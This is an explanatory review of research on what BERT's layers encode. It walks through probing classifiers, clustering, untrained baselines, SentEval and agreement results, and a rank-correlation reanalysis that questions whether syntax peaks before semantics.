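# What BERT's layers encode: evidence from probing and clustering

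## BERT, its layers and the linguistic terms used to describe them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It turns each word of a passage into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the passage, find names in it or pick out the answer to a question. It does not write text. BERT computes these vectors in steps called layers, each of which revises the output of the one below. Linguists have long described sentences at several levels, from the form of words through syntax (how words combine into phrases and sentences) to semantics (meaning), and researchers soon asked whether BERT's layers correspond to those levels. A well-known answer from 2019 is that the low layers encode surface features such as sentence length, the middle layers encode syntax and the top layers encode semantics.

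BERT is an old model, but researchers have done more work of this kind on it than on any other. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer models like BERT and found that 30% of the results concern BERT. Its published weights have not changed since 2018, so measurements from 2019 still apply.

### One sentence through BERT-base

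*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million weights. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights. The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can illustrate what a layer of BERT-base does. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence to explain English grammar, and *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) later uses it as input to BERT.

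A tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. All nine words here are common enough to stay whole, but a rarer word such as "embeddings" is split into several pieces. The tokenizer also adds a [CLS] token at the start and a separator token at the end, for a total of eleven tokens.

Layer 0 gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input, since BERT can take two at once. Here the vectors for the three occurrences of "the" differ only because of their positions, and the vector for "keys" contains no information about cabinets or tables.

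The twelve layers then mix in context. Each has two parts, which BERT takes over from the Transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The first part is self-attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value (this "key" has nothing to do with the keys in the sentence). To update "are", it multiplies the query of "are" with the key of each of the eleven tokens, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

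Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If the query vector for "are" matches the key vector for its subject, "keys", that word gets a large weight, and the vector for "are" then includes the information that "keys" is plural. BERT-base runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer and combines their outputs.

The second part, a feed-forward step, processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

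Both parts add their result to their input instead of replacing it, and then rescale the sum: LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). This addition, called the residual connection, makes it harder to tell which layer computed something. Information computed in layer 2 may still be present in layer 9, so a good score at layer 9 does not show that layer 9 computed it.

BERT produces thirteen vectors for each of eleven tokens, counting layer 0, or 143 in all. Within a single layer, any token can draw on any other, to its left or right and at any distance, so connecting distant tokens does not in itself require more layers. A layer depends on earlier ones when it uses something they have computed, such as which noun is the subject.

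The [CLS] token does not represent a word. Its vector combines information from the other tokens, and researchers often use it to represent the whole sentence. Jawahar and colleagues took it from every layer for their sentence-level tests. But Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that the final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training on a particular task. A poor score from [CLS] may only mean that the information is in the vectors of other tokens.

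### The two training tasks

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), without grammatical labels. The main task was masked language modelling. A program picks 15% of the tokens at random, then replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. It does not mask all of them because the mask token does not appear when people later use the model. BERT must then predict each original token from the final-layer vector at its position.

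Suppose the program hides "are". Judging by the nearby words alone, either "is" or "are" could fill the gap, and the closest noun before it, "cabinet", even suggests "is". Only the subject, "keys", shows that the word must be "are". Training on this task therefore favours weights that capture some grammar, even though the task isn't defined in terms of grammar.

In next-sentence prediction, BERT receives two passages. Half the time the second followed the first in the source, and otherwise it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. A classifier on the final [CLS] vector predicts whether the second passage followed the first, and the finished model is right 97 to 98% of the time. Users normally then fine-tune BERT, adjusting all its weights for their own task. Most studies of its layers examine the model before fine-tuning.

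### The linguistic terms

A word's part of speech is its grammatical class: "keys" is a noun, "are" a verb, "to" a preposition.

A chunk is a short phrase that never overlaps with another. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) set out the scheme that BERT researchers later borrowed. It divides a sentence like this: The keys / to / the cabinet / are / on / the table. "The keys", "the cabinet" and "the table" are noun phrase (NP) chunks, and "are" is a verb phrase (VP) chunk. A chunk stops at its main word, so a prepositional chunk, such as "to" or "on", usually holds just the preposition.

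Constituents, unlike chunks, can contain other constituents. "The keys to the cabinet" is a noun phrase that contains the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", which in turn contains the noun phrase "the cabinet". Together, a sentence's constituents form a tree. Neighbouring words are often enough to identify a chunk, but identifying the longer noun phrase requires some understanding of how its parts fit together.

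Dependencies describe much the same structure using labelled links between single words. Linzen and colleagues link "keys" to "are" as its subject. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) tests BERT with a different scheme, in which the subject of "Atmosphere is always fun" attaches to "fun" rather than "is". Which answer counts as correct therefore depends partly on the annotators' theory of grammar.

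A semantic role is the part that something plays in an event or state. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher and John is the one pushed. A role can stay the same when the syntax changes. The door is what opens in both "Mary opened the door" and "The door opened", though it is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. In the cabinet sentence, the keys are the thing with a location.

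Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table, so bring them here", "them" and "the keys to the cabinet" corefer.

Agreement is the match in form between a verb and its subject, as in "the keys are" and "the key is". An attractor is a noun that stands between the two and differs from the subject in number. In "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is an attractor, because matching the verb to the nearest noun would give "is". Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads word by word, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of cases overall but in 17.6% of those with four attractors. A version that received only the common nouns still got about 95% right overall. High average accuracy on agreement is therefore easy to reach, and sentences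 with attractors provide most of the evidence about whether a model tracks the subject.

Researchers usually classify roles and coreference as semantics, the other terms as syntax, and sentence length and the presence of a word as surface features. These categories are not sharply divided, however. Jawahar and colleagues, who used an existing set of tests, classify the subject's number (singular or plural) as semantic but treat agreement, which depends on that number, as a test of syntax.

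### Probes, clusters and untrained networks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a model's vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) defines it as a function g from f_l(x), the representation of input x at layer l, to a property z. A researcher freezes BERT's weights, runs it over sentences that linguists have labelled, and records the vectors from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these vectors and tests it on the rest. For example, given the 768 numbers for "keys" at layer 3, the probe should predict "noun". Repeating this for every layer gives a curve of scores, and most claims about BERT's layers are about the shape of such curves. The scores depend on the probe and its training data as well as on BERT.

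Clustering requires no classifier. An algorithm such as k-means groups the vectors by how close they lie to one another, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match known labels. Jeffrey Elman clustered the activations of small networks around 1990 and found that they fell into word classes, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) recount in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. Clustering phrases requires a single vector for each phrase. A common method, from *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), joins the vectors of the first and last tokens, their element-by-element product and their difference, which gives 3,072 numbers for BERT-base. Because clustering learns nothing from the labels, it cannot memorise them, but it may miss a distinction that a probe finds easily. A probe can pick out the few directions in which nouns and verbs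 differ and ignore the rest, while k-means measures distance across all directions.

Probing and clustering both need a baseline, and one standard choice is the same network with random weights. The gap between trained and untrained BERT shows what training added. A probe can still recover a good deal from the untrained network, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it and the residual connections carry layer 0 upward. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, cite earlier work in which untrained LSTMs beat many trained ones at tasks such as predicting which words a sentence contains. Tenney and colleagues also compared BERT with its own layer 0, which shows how well a probe can do from the word alone. On part of speech, layer 0 scored 88.4 out of 100 and a mixture of all BERT-base's layers scored 96.7, so context adds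 only about eight points.

### Present, extractable or used

A good probe score invites the conclusion that BERT "knows" a property, and that word covers three different claims.

In one sense, a layer encodes linguistic information if that information is present in its vectors. This is close to trivial for a whole sentence, because layer 0 already holds the words and their order, which are enough for a reader to work out the grammar. It is less trivial for a single vector. For example, the vector for "are" may or may not reflect that the subject is plural.

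Saying that a layer encodes a property can also mean that the property is easy to extract. A large enough probe could in principle do the parsing itself, and its success would then tell us little about BERT. Researchers interested in ease of extraction therefore prefer simple probes, often linear ones, or measure how much effort a probe needs. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, reports an argument that research should focus on ease of extraction rather than the amount of information. Most layer curves are also most naturally read as measuring ease of extraction. When a score falls from layer 7 to layer 12, the property has become harder for that probe to extract, but it may still be present.

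An ordinary probe cannot show whether BERT uses the information the probe recovers, because the probe is trained after BERT has finished training and has no effect on BERT's predictions. Belinkov and Glass describe a machine translation system in which a classifier recovered the tense of a sentence from the system's vectors about 90% of the time, but the system's own translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Testing whether a model uses a property requires intervening in the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from BERT's vectors, examined how its word predictions changed, and concluded that a high probe score does not mean the model relies on the property.

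More recent work supports this. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and found that the probes' scores did not predict how well a model tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yet only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene in the model. Most of what researchers have established about BERT's layers concerns what information can be extracted from them.

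### The order reported before BERT

The idea that higher layers encode higher linguistic levels came from work on BERT's predecessors. Peters and colleagues trained language models using LSTMs, a six-layer Transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network. Each paired a model that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word. In all three designs, they reported morphology (the form of words, such as the plural -s) at layer 0, local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range meaning near the top.

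The evidence is uneven. For layer 0, it comes from analogies. The vectors got 74 to 87% correct on pairs like bird and birds, but did worse on pairs like Athens and Greece, where the LSTM scored 11.5% and the Transformer 48.8%. "Little semantics" therefore describes the LSTM better than the Transformer, and BERT is a Transformer. Layer 0 in these models also built each word's vector from its letters, which BERT's layer 0 does not do.

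A linear probe for part of speech did best at the first, second or third layer, depending on the design, but its best accuracy was between 97.2% and 97.4% for every design. Performance on constituents peaked at the same layer or a higher one. To test coreference, the researchers took 904 sentences with a pronoun and, in each, chose the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. At the best layers, which were near the top, this method picked the right noun 52 to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for the best simple rule.

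The evidence that BERT's top layers encode meaning comes largely from one task, coreference. A pronoun tends to be further from its noun than the words of a phrase are from each other, so the pattern could reflect distance as much as any divide between syntax and semantics. Peters and colleagues attributed part of it to constituents being more local than coreference. They also found that the middle layers worked best for other tasks, while the top layers specialised in predicting words.

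Jawahar and colleagues asked whether the same order appears in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words instead of continuing a text. They concluded that it does, with surface features encoded in lower layers than syntax, and syntax in lower layers than semantics. This account is called the pipeline view of BERT.

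## Classifiers trained on one layer at a time

The main evidence for the pipeline view comes from ten probing tests. Jawahar and colleagues ran sentences through the uncased version of BERT-base, which converts all text to lower case, and recorded the [CLS] vector at each of the twelve layers. They trained a separate small classifier on those vectors for each layer and test, then did the same with an untrained BERT.

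Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) wrote the tests to compare older sentence encoders, in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, and released them with the SentEval toolkit. Each test has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all 5 to 28 words long, from a large collection of books. BERT's training text included the same collection, so it may have contained many of these sentences. That could help BERT most on the tests that involve spotting altered sentences.

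### The ten tests

Two tests concern surface features. For sentence length, the probe sorts sentences into six length ranges. For word content, each sentence contains exactly one of 1,000 medium-frequency words, and the probe identifies which one.

Three tests concern syntax. For tree depth, the probe predicts the length of the longest path from the top of a sentence's constituent tree down to a word, which ranges from 5 to 12. Conneau and colleagues chose the sentences so that depth would not simply follow sentence length. One 22-token sentence, which ends "my fears, and my thoughts were my business", has a depth of only 5. For top constituents, the probe identifies the sequence of phrases just below the top of the tree, choosing between the 19 most common sequences and "other". For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase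 and a verb phrase. For bigram shift, the probe decides whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?"

Conneau and colleagues classify the other five tests as semantic. For tense, the probe predicts whether the main verb is present or past. For subject number and object number, it predicts whether the subject or object of the main clause is singular or plural. In "Mary opened the doors", the tense is past, the subject is singular and the object is plural. For odd word out, a program replaced one noun or verb in half the sentences with another that fits its immediate neighbours about equally well, and the probe classifies each sentence as intact or altered. For example, "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful" originally ended in "ploy". For coordination inversion, the program swapped two joined clauses, which produced sentences such as "I can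 still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

The table gives the main results in percent. The ceiling is Conneau and colleagues' estimate of the best score one could reasonably expect. The gain is the trained score minus the untrained score at the same layer.

| Test | Group | Always guessing the commonest answer | Ceiling | Best layer (score) | Score at layer 12 | Best layer by gain (gain) |
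|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 20.0 | 100 | 3 (96.2) | 69.5 | 3 (3.9) |
| Word content | Surface | 0.5 | 100 | 4 (69.8) | 49.1 | 4 (69.6) |
| Tree depth | Syntax | 17.9 | 84.0 | 6 (41.3) | 34.7 | 6 (13.0) |
| Top constituents | Syntax | 5.0 | 84.0 | 7 (84.1) | 76.5 | 9–10 (39.8) |
| Bigram shift | Syntax | 50.0 | 98.0 | 9 (87.0) | 86.4 | 9 (37.1) |
| Tense | Semantics | 50.0 | 85.0 | 9 (90.0) | 89.5 | 9 (28.0) |
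| Subject number | Semantics | 50.0 | 88.0 | 6 (88.1) | 84.0 | 9 (22.9) |
| Object number | Semantics | 50.0 | 86.5 | 7 (82.2) | 78.7 | 1 (26.3), an outlier; otherwise 7 (21.1) |
| Odd word out | Semantics | 50.0 | 81.2 | 12 (65.2) | 65.2 | 12 (15.3) |
| Coordination inversion | Semantics | 50.0 | 85.0 | 9 (78.7) | 74.9 | 9 (28.9) |

An automatic parser produced the labels for tense, number, tree depth and top constituents. The ceiling on each test is the share of these labels found correct in a check of 200 sentences. BERT scores five points above the ceiling on tense. The small sample could explain a few of those points, but the probe has probably also learned some of the parser's mistakes. Small differences between layers on these tests are therefore weak evidence that one layer encodes grammar better than another.

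### Subtracting the untrained baseline

Subtracting untrained BERT's score from trained BERT's can change which layer is best. On the top constituents task, trained BERT scores highest at layer 7, with 84.1%. Untrained BERT scores 44.6% there, so training adds 39.5 points. The largest gain is 39.8 points, at both layer 9 (83.1% minus 43.3%) and layer 10 (81.7% minus 41.9%).

The gain for subject number changes in the same way, rising from 21.9 points at layer 6 (88.1 minus 66.2) to 22.9 at layer 9 (87.6 minus 64.7).

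Object number shows how this calculation can go wrong. Its largest gain is at layer 1, but only because untrained BERT scored 50.4% there, no better than guessing. The untrained score rises to 63.5% at layer 2. A second layer of random weights should not make a property easier to extract, so the layer 1 probe probably failed to train properly. Without that value, object number stays at layer 7.

By gain, four of the ten tests peak at layer 9 alone, and top constituents is tied between layers 9 and 10. But the best layer is less certain than it appears in the table. The shifts in peak layer come from differences of 0.3 and 1.0 points, and Jawahar and colleagues report a single score for each layer and test, with no measure of how much it would vary if they retrained the probe.

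### Sentence length and word position

Sentence length is the only test on which training clearly lowers the score. Untrained BERT gets about 91 to 92% at every layer. Trained BERT reaches 96.2% at layer 3, but it scores lower than the untrained network from layer 6 onwards and is 21.4 points lower at the last layer.

An untrained network can do well here because it can preserve sentence length by accident. With random weights, self-attention comes close to a plain average over all tokens. Each token's layer 0 vector includes a vector for its position, so an average over ten positions differs from an average over twenty. Averaging preserves less information about single words, and untrained BERT never gets above 0.5% on word content. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the trained network stores more complex information in its upper layers in place of basic features like length. Conneau and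 colleagues had seen a similar pattern in older encoders trained to translate or to predict the next sentence. As training went on, scores on sentence length fell, while most others levelled off.

A more direct test confirms that position information fades in higher layers. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) trained a simple classifier to identify, for example, the fifth token of a sentence from each token's vector alone. On BERT-base, the classifier is almost perfect at layers 1 to 3, but its accuracy drops sharply from layer 4, especially for tokens further into the sentence. BERT receives position information only at layer 0, so later layers cannot restore it once it is lost.

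Some of the low scores on surface tests come from using the [CLS] token. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, compared it with a plain average of all the token vectors, scaling scores so that 100 is the best result of any model they tried. Averaged over layers, [CLS] scored 45.6 on surface tests and the plain average scored 78.9. The gap was much smaller on syntactic tests (78.2 against 86.0) and semantic tests (90.3 against 93.7). But sentence length is also harder to predict from the averaged vectors in later layers. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained a probe to predict the exact number of words from these vectors, and its accuracy fell from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last. In the upper layers, the remaining information about length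 was mostly in the vectors of the full stop and the separator token, which mark where the sentence ends.

Some kinds of structure become easier to extract as position becomes harder. Lin and colleagues trained a probe to find a sentence's main auxiliary verb, using only sentences where it is also the first auxiliary, such as "the cat will sleep". They then tested the probe on sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first auxiliary, "can", is the wrong answer. In BERT-base the probe was nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11, although nothing in its training favoured finding the main auxiliary over picking the first one.

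A similar test on subject nouns gave mixed results. After training on sentences like "the bee can sting", the probe correctly chose "bee" in "the queen bee can sting" at the later layers of BERT-base. With BERT-large it did worse than chance, which Lin and colleagues could not explain. On "the queen's bee can sting", it did poorly with both models. They suspect that BERT confuses the possessive 's with the short form of "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject. If so, they argue, BERT's vectors reflect local clues to structure instead of a unified analysis of the whole sentence.

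### Subject–verb agreement

Jawahar and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement. Their probe uses the vector at the masked verb's position, instead of the [CLS] vector, to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The sentences come from Linzen and colleagues, and the results below, in percent, are split by the number of attractors between subject and verb.

| Layer | No attractors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
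|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 47.1 | 29.8 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 63.1 | 43.7 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| 8 | **95.7** | **75.7** | **58.7** | 48.9 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | **50.3** | **48.9** |
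| 10 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 51.5 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| 11 | 94.3 | 66.6 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 42.7 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 |

Layer 8 performs best with up to two attractors, and layer 9 with three or four. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers for long-distance dependencies. But the average distance between subject and verb grows with the number of attractors, from 1.5 words to 13.3, so the table cannot separate the effect of distance from that of misleading nouns.

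The low scores in the upper right of the table are worse than chance. There are only two possible answers, so a probe with no useful information should be right about half the time. If a probe scores 20%, reversing all its answers would give 80%, so the vector must contain information about number, but from the wrong noun. With four attractors, the nouns between the subject and the verb all differ in number from the subject, and the layer 1 probe usually predicts their number instead of the subject's. Linzen and colleagues also concluded, when one of their LSTMs scored below chance, that attractors mislead a model rather than just making it guess.

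A score near 50% is also ambiguous. At layer 9 with four attractors, the vector could contain no information about the subject, or it could contain information about both the subject and the attractors, which the probe cannot distinguish.

BERT's own predictions help decide between these possibilities. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) tested the model without training a probe. He masked the verb in sentences like "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT scored "is" or "are" higher. On the sentences from Linzen and colleagues, BERT-base chose the right form 97% of the time with one, two or four attractors and 96% with three.

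BERT makes that choice from the layer 12 vector at the masked position, where Jawahar and colleagues' probe scored between 46 and 63% on sentences with attractors. So the vector contains the information about the subject, but the probe fails to extract it. The two sets of sentences differ somewhat. Goldberg left out verbs missing from BERT's vocabulary, as well as cases with "is" and "are", because a noun after the verb can give the answer away. But leaving out easy cases should lower his scores, and he notes that they are generally a bit higher with "is" and "are" included. The probe's low scores more likely come from its training. In most ordinary sentences the nearest noun gives the right answer, so a probe can do well in training without distinguishing the subject from other nouns. The agreement table therefore shows which layers make the subject's number easiest for such a probe to detect,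 and it greatly understates what BERT can do.

Goldberg also tested BERT-base on 383 pairs of nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random words of the same type. It was right 83% of the time, compared with about 74% for an earlier LSTM. On artificial sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "the keys to the cabinet are", it scored 85%, the same as people. The comparison with LSTMs favors BERT, which was trained on more text and could see the words after the verb. BERT's lower score on nonsense suggests that its 97% on natural sentences depends partly on which nouns and verbs make sense together. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to more languages and more kinds of agreement. BERT still did well, though slightly less so over longer distances and with more distracting nouns.

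### Whether syntax peaks before semantics

In the ten-test table, the surface tests peak at layers 3 and 4, below all the others, which fits the pipeline view. The division between syntax and semantics is much less clear. The syntactic tests peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic ones at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12.

Rogers and colleagues called the conclusion surprising because only one semantic test peaks at the last layer, while three others peak around the middle and then get considerably worse. Scores on those three, subject number, object number and coordination inversion, fall by about four points each by layer 12. Scores on two syntactic tests, tree depth and top constituents, fall by around seven points, which might support a weaker claim that semantics survives better in the upper layers. But the score on bigram shift, also a syntactic test, falls by only 0.6.

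Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, put a number on the fit. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of tests and checks whether the one from the higher linguistic level also peaks at the higher layer:

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, C is the number in the expected order, and D is the number in reverse order. T₁ is the number of pairs from the same linguistic level, and T₂ is the number of pairs that peak at the same layer. A perfect match without ties gives 1, and no relation gives 0.

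The ten tests form 45 pairs. Of these, 24 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, with T₁ = 14 and T₂ = 5, so τ = 21 / √(31 × 40) = 0.596. Much of this apparent support for the pipeline view comes from the surface tests, which appear in 16 of the 24 pairs in the expected order. Without them, 8 pairs are in the expected order, 3 are reversed and 4 are tied, and τ falls to 0.269. With only eight tests, a value that low could easily arise by chance.

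Niu and colleagues also tried giving each test its own layer, choosing the arrangement with the highest combined accuracy. The correlation was then 0.455 for all ten tests and 0.049 without the surface tests. The tense test shows why the result changes so much. Its score is almost flat across the upper half of the network, varying by just 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. The new arrangement moves it from layer 9 to layer 5, which lowers its score by half a point and places a "semantic" test below all the syntactic ones.

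The gains over untrained BERT are no stronger as evidence. The gains for top constituents are equal at layers 9 and 10, so the test could be placed at either layer. Without the faulty value for object number, τ for the syntactic and semantic tests is about 0.30 if top constituents is placed at layer 9 and 0.11 if it is placed at layer 10.

To see whether the result depended on a single training run, Niu and colleagues built their own probe, which learns how much weight to give each layer and token. They trained it from 20 random starting points for every test. The correlation was 0.503 over all the tests and 0.134 without the surface tests. So these ten tests support a division between surface features and everything else, but not between syntax and semantics.

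### Whether number and tense are semantic

These correlations rest on the assumption that tense and number are semantic. Conneau and colleagues classed them that way because the encoders they studied treat each word as an indivisible unit. The encoders have no access to endings such as -s or -ed, so they must learn from a word's usage that it refers to several things or to the past. Conneau and colleagues also called the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tests "somewhat arbitrary".

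The reason applies less well to BERT, whose tokenizer splits some words into a stem and an ending. Mohebbi and colleagues measured which tokens contribute most to a probe's answer. For tense, the endings -ed and -s ranked high throughout the network. For object number, the ending -s and the articles "a" and "an" ranked high. After the first few layers, BERT's vectors for -s also separated into two groups, one for plural nouns and one for present-tense verbs. This looks more like grammar than meaning, and Niu and colleagues agree that number and tense are arguably syntactic or morphological.

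A probe may not need to find the main verb or its subject. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the tense sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The corresponding figures are 75.9% for subject number and 78.7% for object number. An average of fixed word vectors, which contains no information about word order, scored 89.1% on tense, less than a point below BERT's best layer. Mohebbi and colleagues left subject number out of their analysis because they found so many labelling errors in the data.

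In independent work, Ma and colleagues also probed the [CLS] vector with a linear classifier. They found that the classifier identified tense and both kinds of number best from the middle layers, while the top layers gave better results on most of their other tests.

Reclassifying tense and number as syntax strengthens the evidence for the pipeline view. It leaves only odd word out and coordination inversion as semantic tests. Of the twelve pairs that combine one of these with a syntactic test, ten are in the expected order and two are tied. With the surface tests excluded, τ rises from 0.269 to about 0.60.

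But two tests are limited evidence for a claim about meaning, and both require the probe to detect that a sentence has been altered. Bigram shift, a test of syntax, requires the same thing and also peaks late, at layer 9. Unusual sentences may simply be easiest to recognise from the upper layers, whatever makes them unusual.

Odd word out is the only test that peaks at layer 12, and it is also BERT's worst two-way test, with a score of 65.2% compared with 81.2% for people. Conneau and colleagues found that one LSTM with random weights scored 73.3% on it, although the LSTM had learned nothing about language beyond the ready-made word vectors in its input. They could see no clear reason for the LSTM's errors. The test may therefore contain clues that have little to do with meaning, so it is weak evidence that BERT encodes semantics in its top layers.

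### Probing the vectors of single words

All ten tests represent each sentence as one vector. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, instead trained linear probes on the vectors of single words or pairs of words. Their probes have less capacity to compute a property that the vectors don't already encode, and their tasks allow a more balanced comparison of syntax and semantics.

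For syntactic dependencies, one probe takes two words and predicts whether a link connects them, and another predicts the link's type. Liu and colleagues set up the same two tasks for semantic dependencies, which link words by their roles in the sentence's meaning. Other tasks include semantic tagging, which labels each word's contribution to meaning, and event factuality, which is predicting whether an event happened. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo left. The great-grandparent task is to name the constituent three levels above a word in the syntax tree.

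The table gives a selection of their results. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Group | Best layer of 12 in BERT-base (score) | Score at layer 12 | Best layer of 24 in BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Syntax | 6 (97.0) | 96.1 | 13–14 |
| Chunks | Syntax | 7 (92.6) | 89.4 | 14 |
| Great-grandparent constituent | Syntax | 8 (66.7) | 62.9 | 16 |
| Syntactic dependency: link or no link | Syntax | 9 (88.8) | 85.9 | 17 |
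| Syntactic dependency: type | Syntax | 8 (95.9) | 94.8 | 16 |
| Semantic tag | Semantics | 6 (93.7) | 92.3 | 13 |
| Semantic dependency: link or no link | Semantics | 9 (86.7) | 82.7 | 17 |
| Semantic dependency: type | Semantics | 8 (93.2) | 90.1 | 15 |
| Event factuality | Semantics | 9 and 11 (75.1) | 73.8 | 19 |
| Coreference | Semantics | 11 (76.9) | 76.8 | 21 |

In BERT-base, classifiers do best at layer 9 when finding a dependency link and at layer 8 when naming its type, whether the dependencies are syntactic or semantic. Semantic tagging and part-of-speech tagging both peak at layer 6. The supposed order of syntax and semantics therefore disappears when the tasks have the same form, and the type of task seems to matter more than the linguistic level.

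Coreference and event factuality do peak later. In BERT-base the evidence for coreference is slight, because its score ranges only from 74.9 to 76.9 across the thirteen layers, and fixed word vectors reach 73.0. The evidence is clearer in BERT-large, where coreference stays near 75 up to layer 17 and then climbs to 81.1 at layer 21, well above the layers where syntax peaks. Grammatical error detection, another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, is hard to describe as semantic, but it also peaks late, at layer 11 of BERT-base and layer 19 of BERT-large. That matches the late peaks for altered sentences in Jawahar and colleagues' tests.

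Studies disagree about which layers best encode chunks. When Jawahar and colleagues clustered phrases by type, the lowest layers gave the best results, but the score of Liu and colleagues' probe rises from 75.6 at layer 1 to 92.6 at layer 7. Rogers and colleagues noted the disagreement and pointed out that the studies use different tasks.

Liu and colleagues did not probe an untrained BERT. Subtracting that baseline shifted the peaks for top constituents and subject number, so it could shift their peaks a little too. They doubt that the upper layers exist to encode meaning, and think some semantic information is probably there because it happens to help predict words.

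## Classifiers that combine layers

A probe trained on only one layer can miss information that BERT spreads across several. Suppose the layer 3 vector for "Toronto" reflects that the word names a city, while the layer 8 vector reflects that the sentence is about sport but retains little information about the city. A probe trained on both vectors could classify "Toronto" as a team here, while a probe trained on only one might fail. Single-layer scores also cannot separate what a layer adds from what it receives through the residual connection.

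*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) reports experiments on Dutch that compare probes trained on single layers with probes trained on each layer together with all those below it. From one layer to the next, the single-layer probe sometimes lost accuracy while the combined probe gained it. This suggests that the higher layer made some new information easier to extract and some old information harder to extract.

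### Edge probing on eight tasks

The best-known study that combines layers is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) by Tenney, Das and Pavlick. The classical pipeline was older language-processing software that ran separate programs in a fixed order. One tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference. The researchers tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar order.

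It uses edge probing, a format from *What do you learn from context?* in which the probe for every task receives one or two spans of a sentence and predicts a label. Most of the examples below use the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board".

| Task | Spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "join" | Verb |
| Constituents | "the board" | Noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "join" and "board" | Object |
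| Named entities | "Pierre Vinken" | Person |
| Semantic roles | "join" and "Pierre Vinken" | The one who joins |
| Coreference | "Pierre Vinken" and "the board" | Different things |
| Semantic proto-roles | "join" and "Pierre Vinken" | Acts deliberately, is aware, and so on |
| Relation classification | "keys" and "drawer", in "She put the keys in the drawer" | A thing and its destination |

Proto-roles replace a single role label with a list of properties, such as whether a participant acts on purpose or changes location. Relation classification sorts pairs of nouns by how they are connected.

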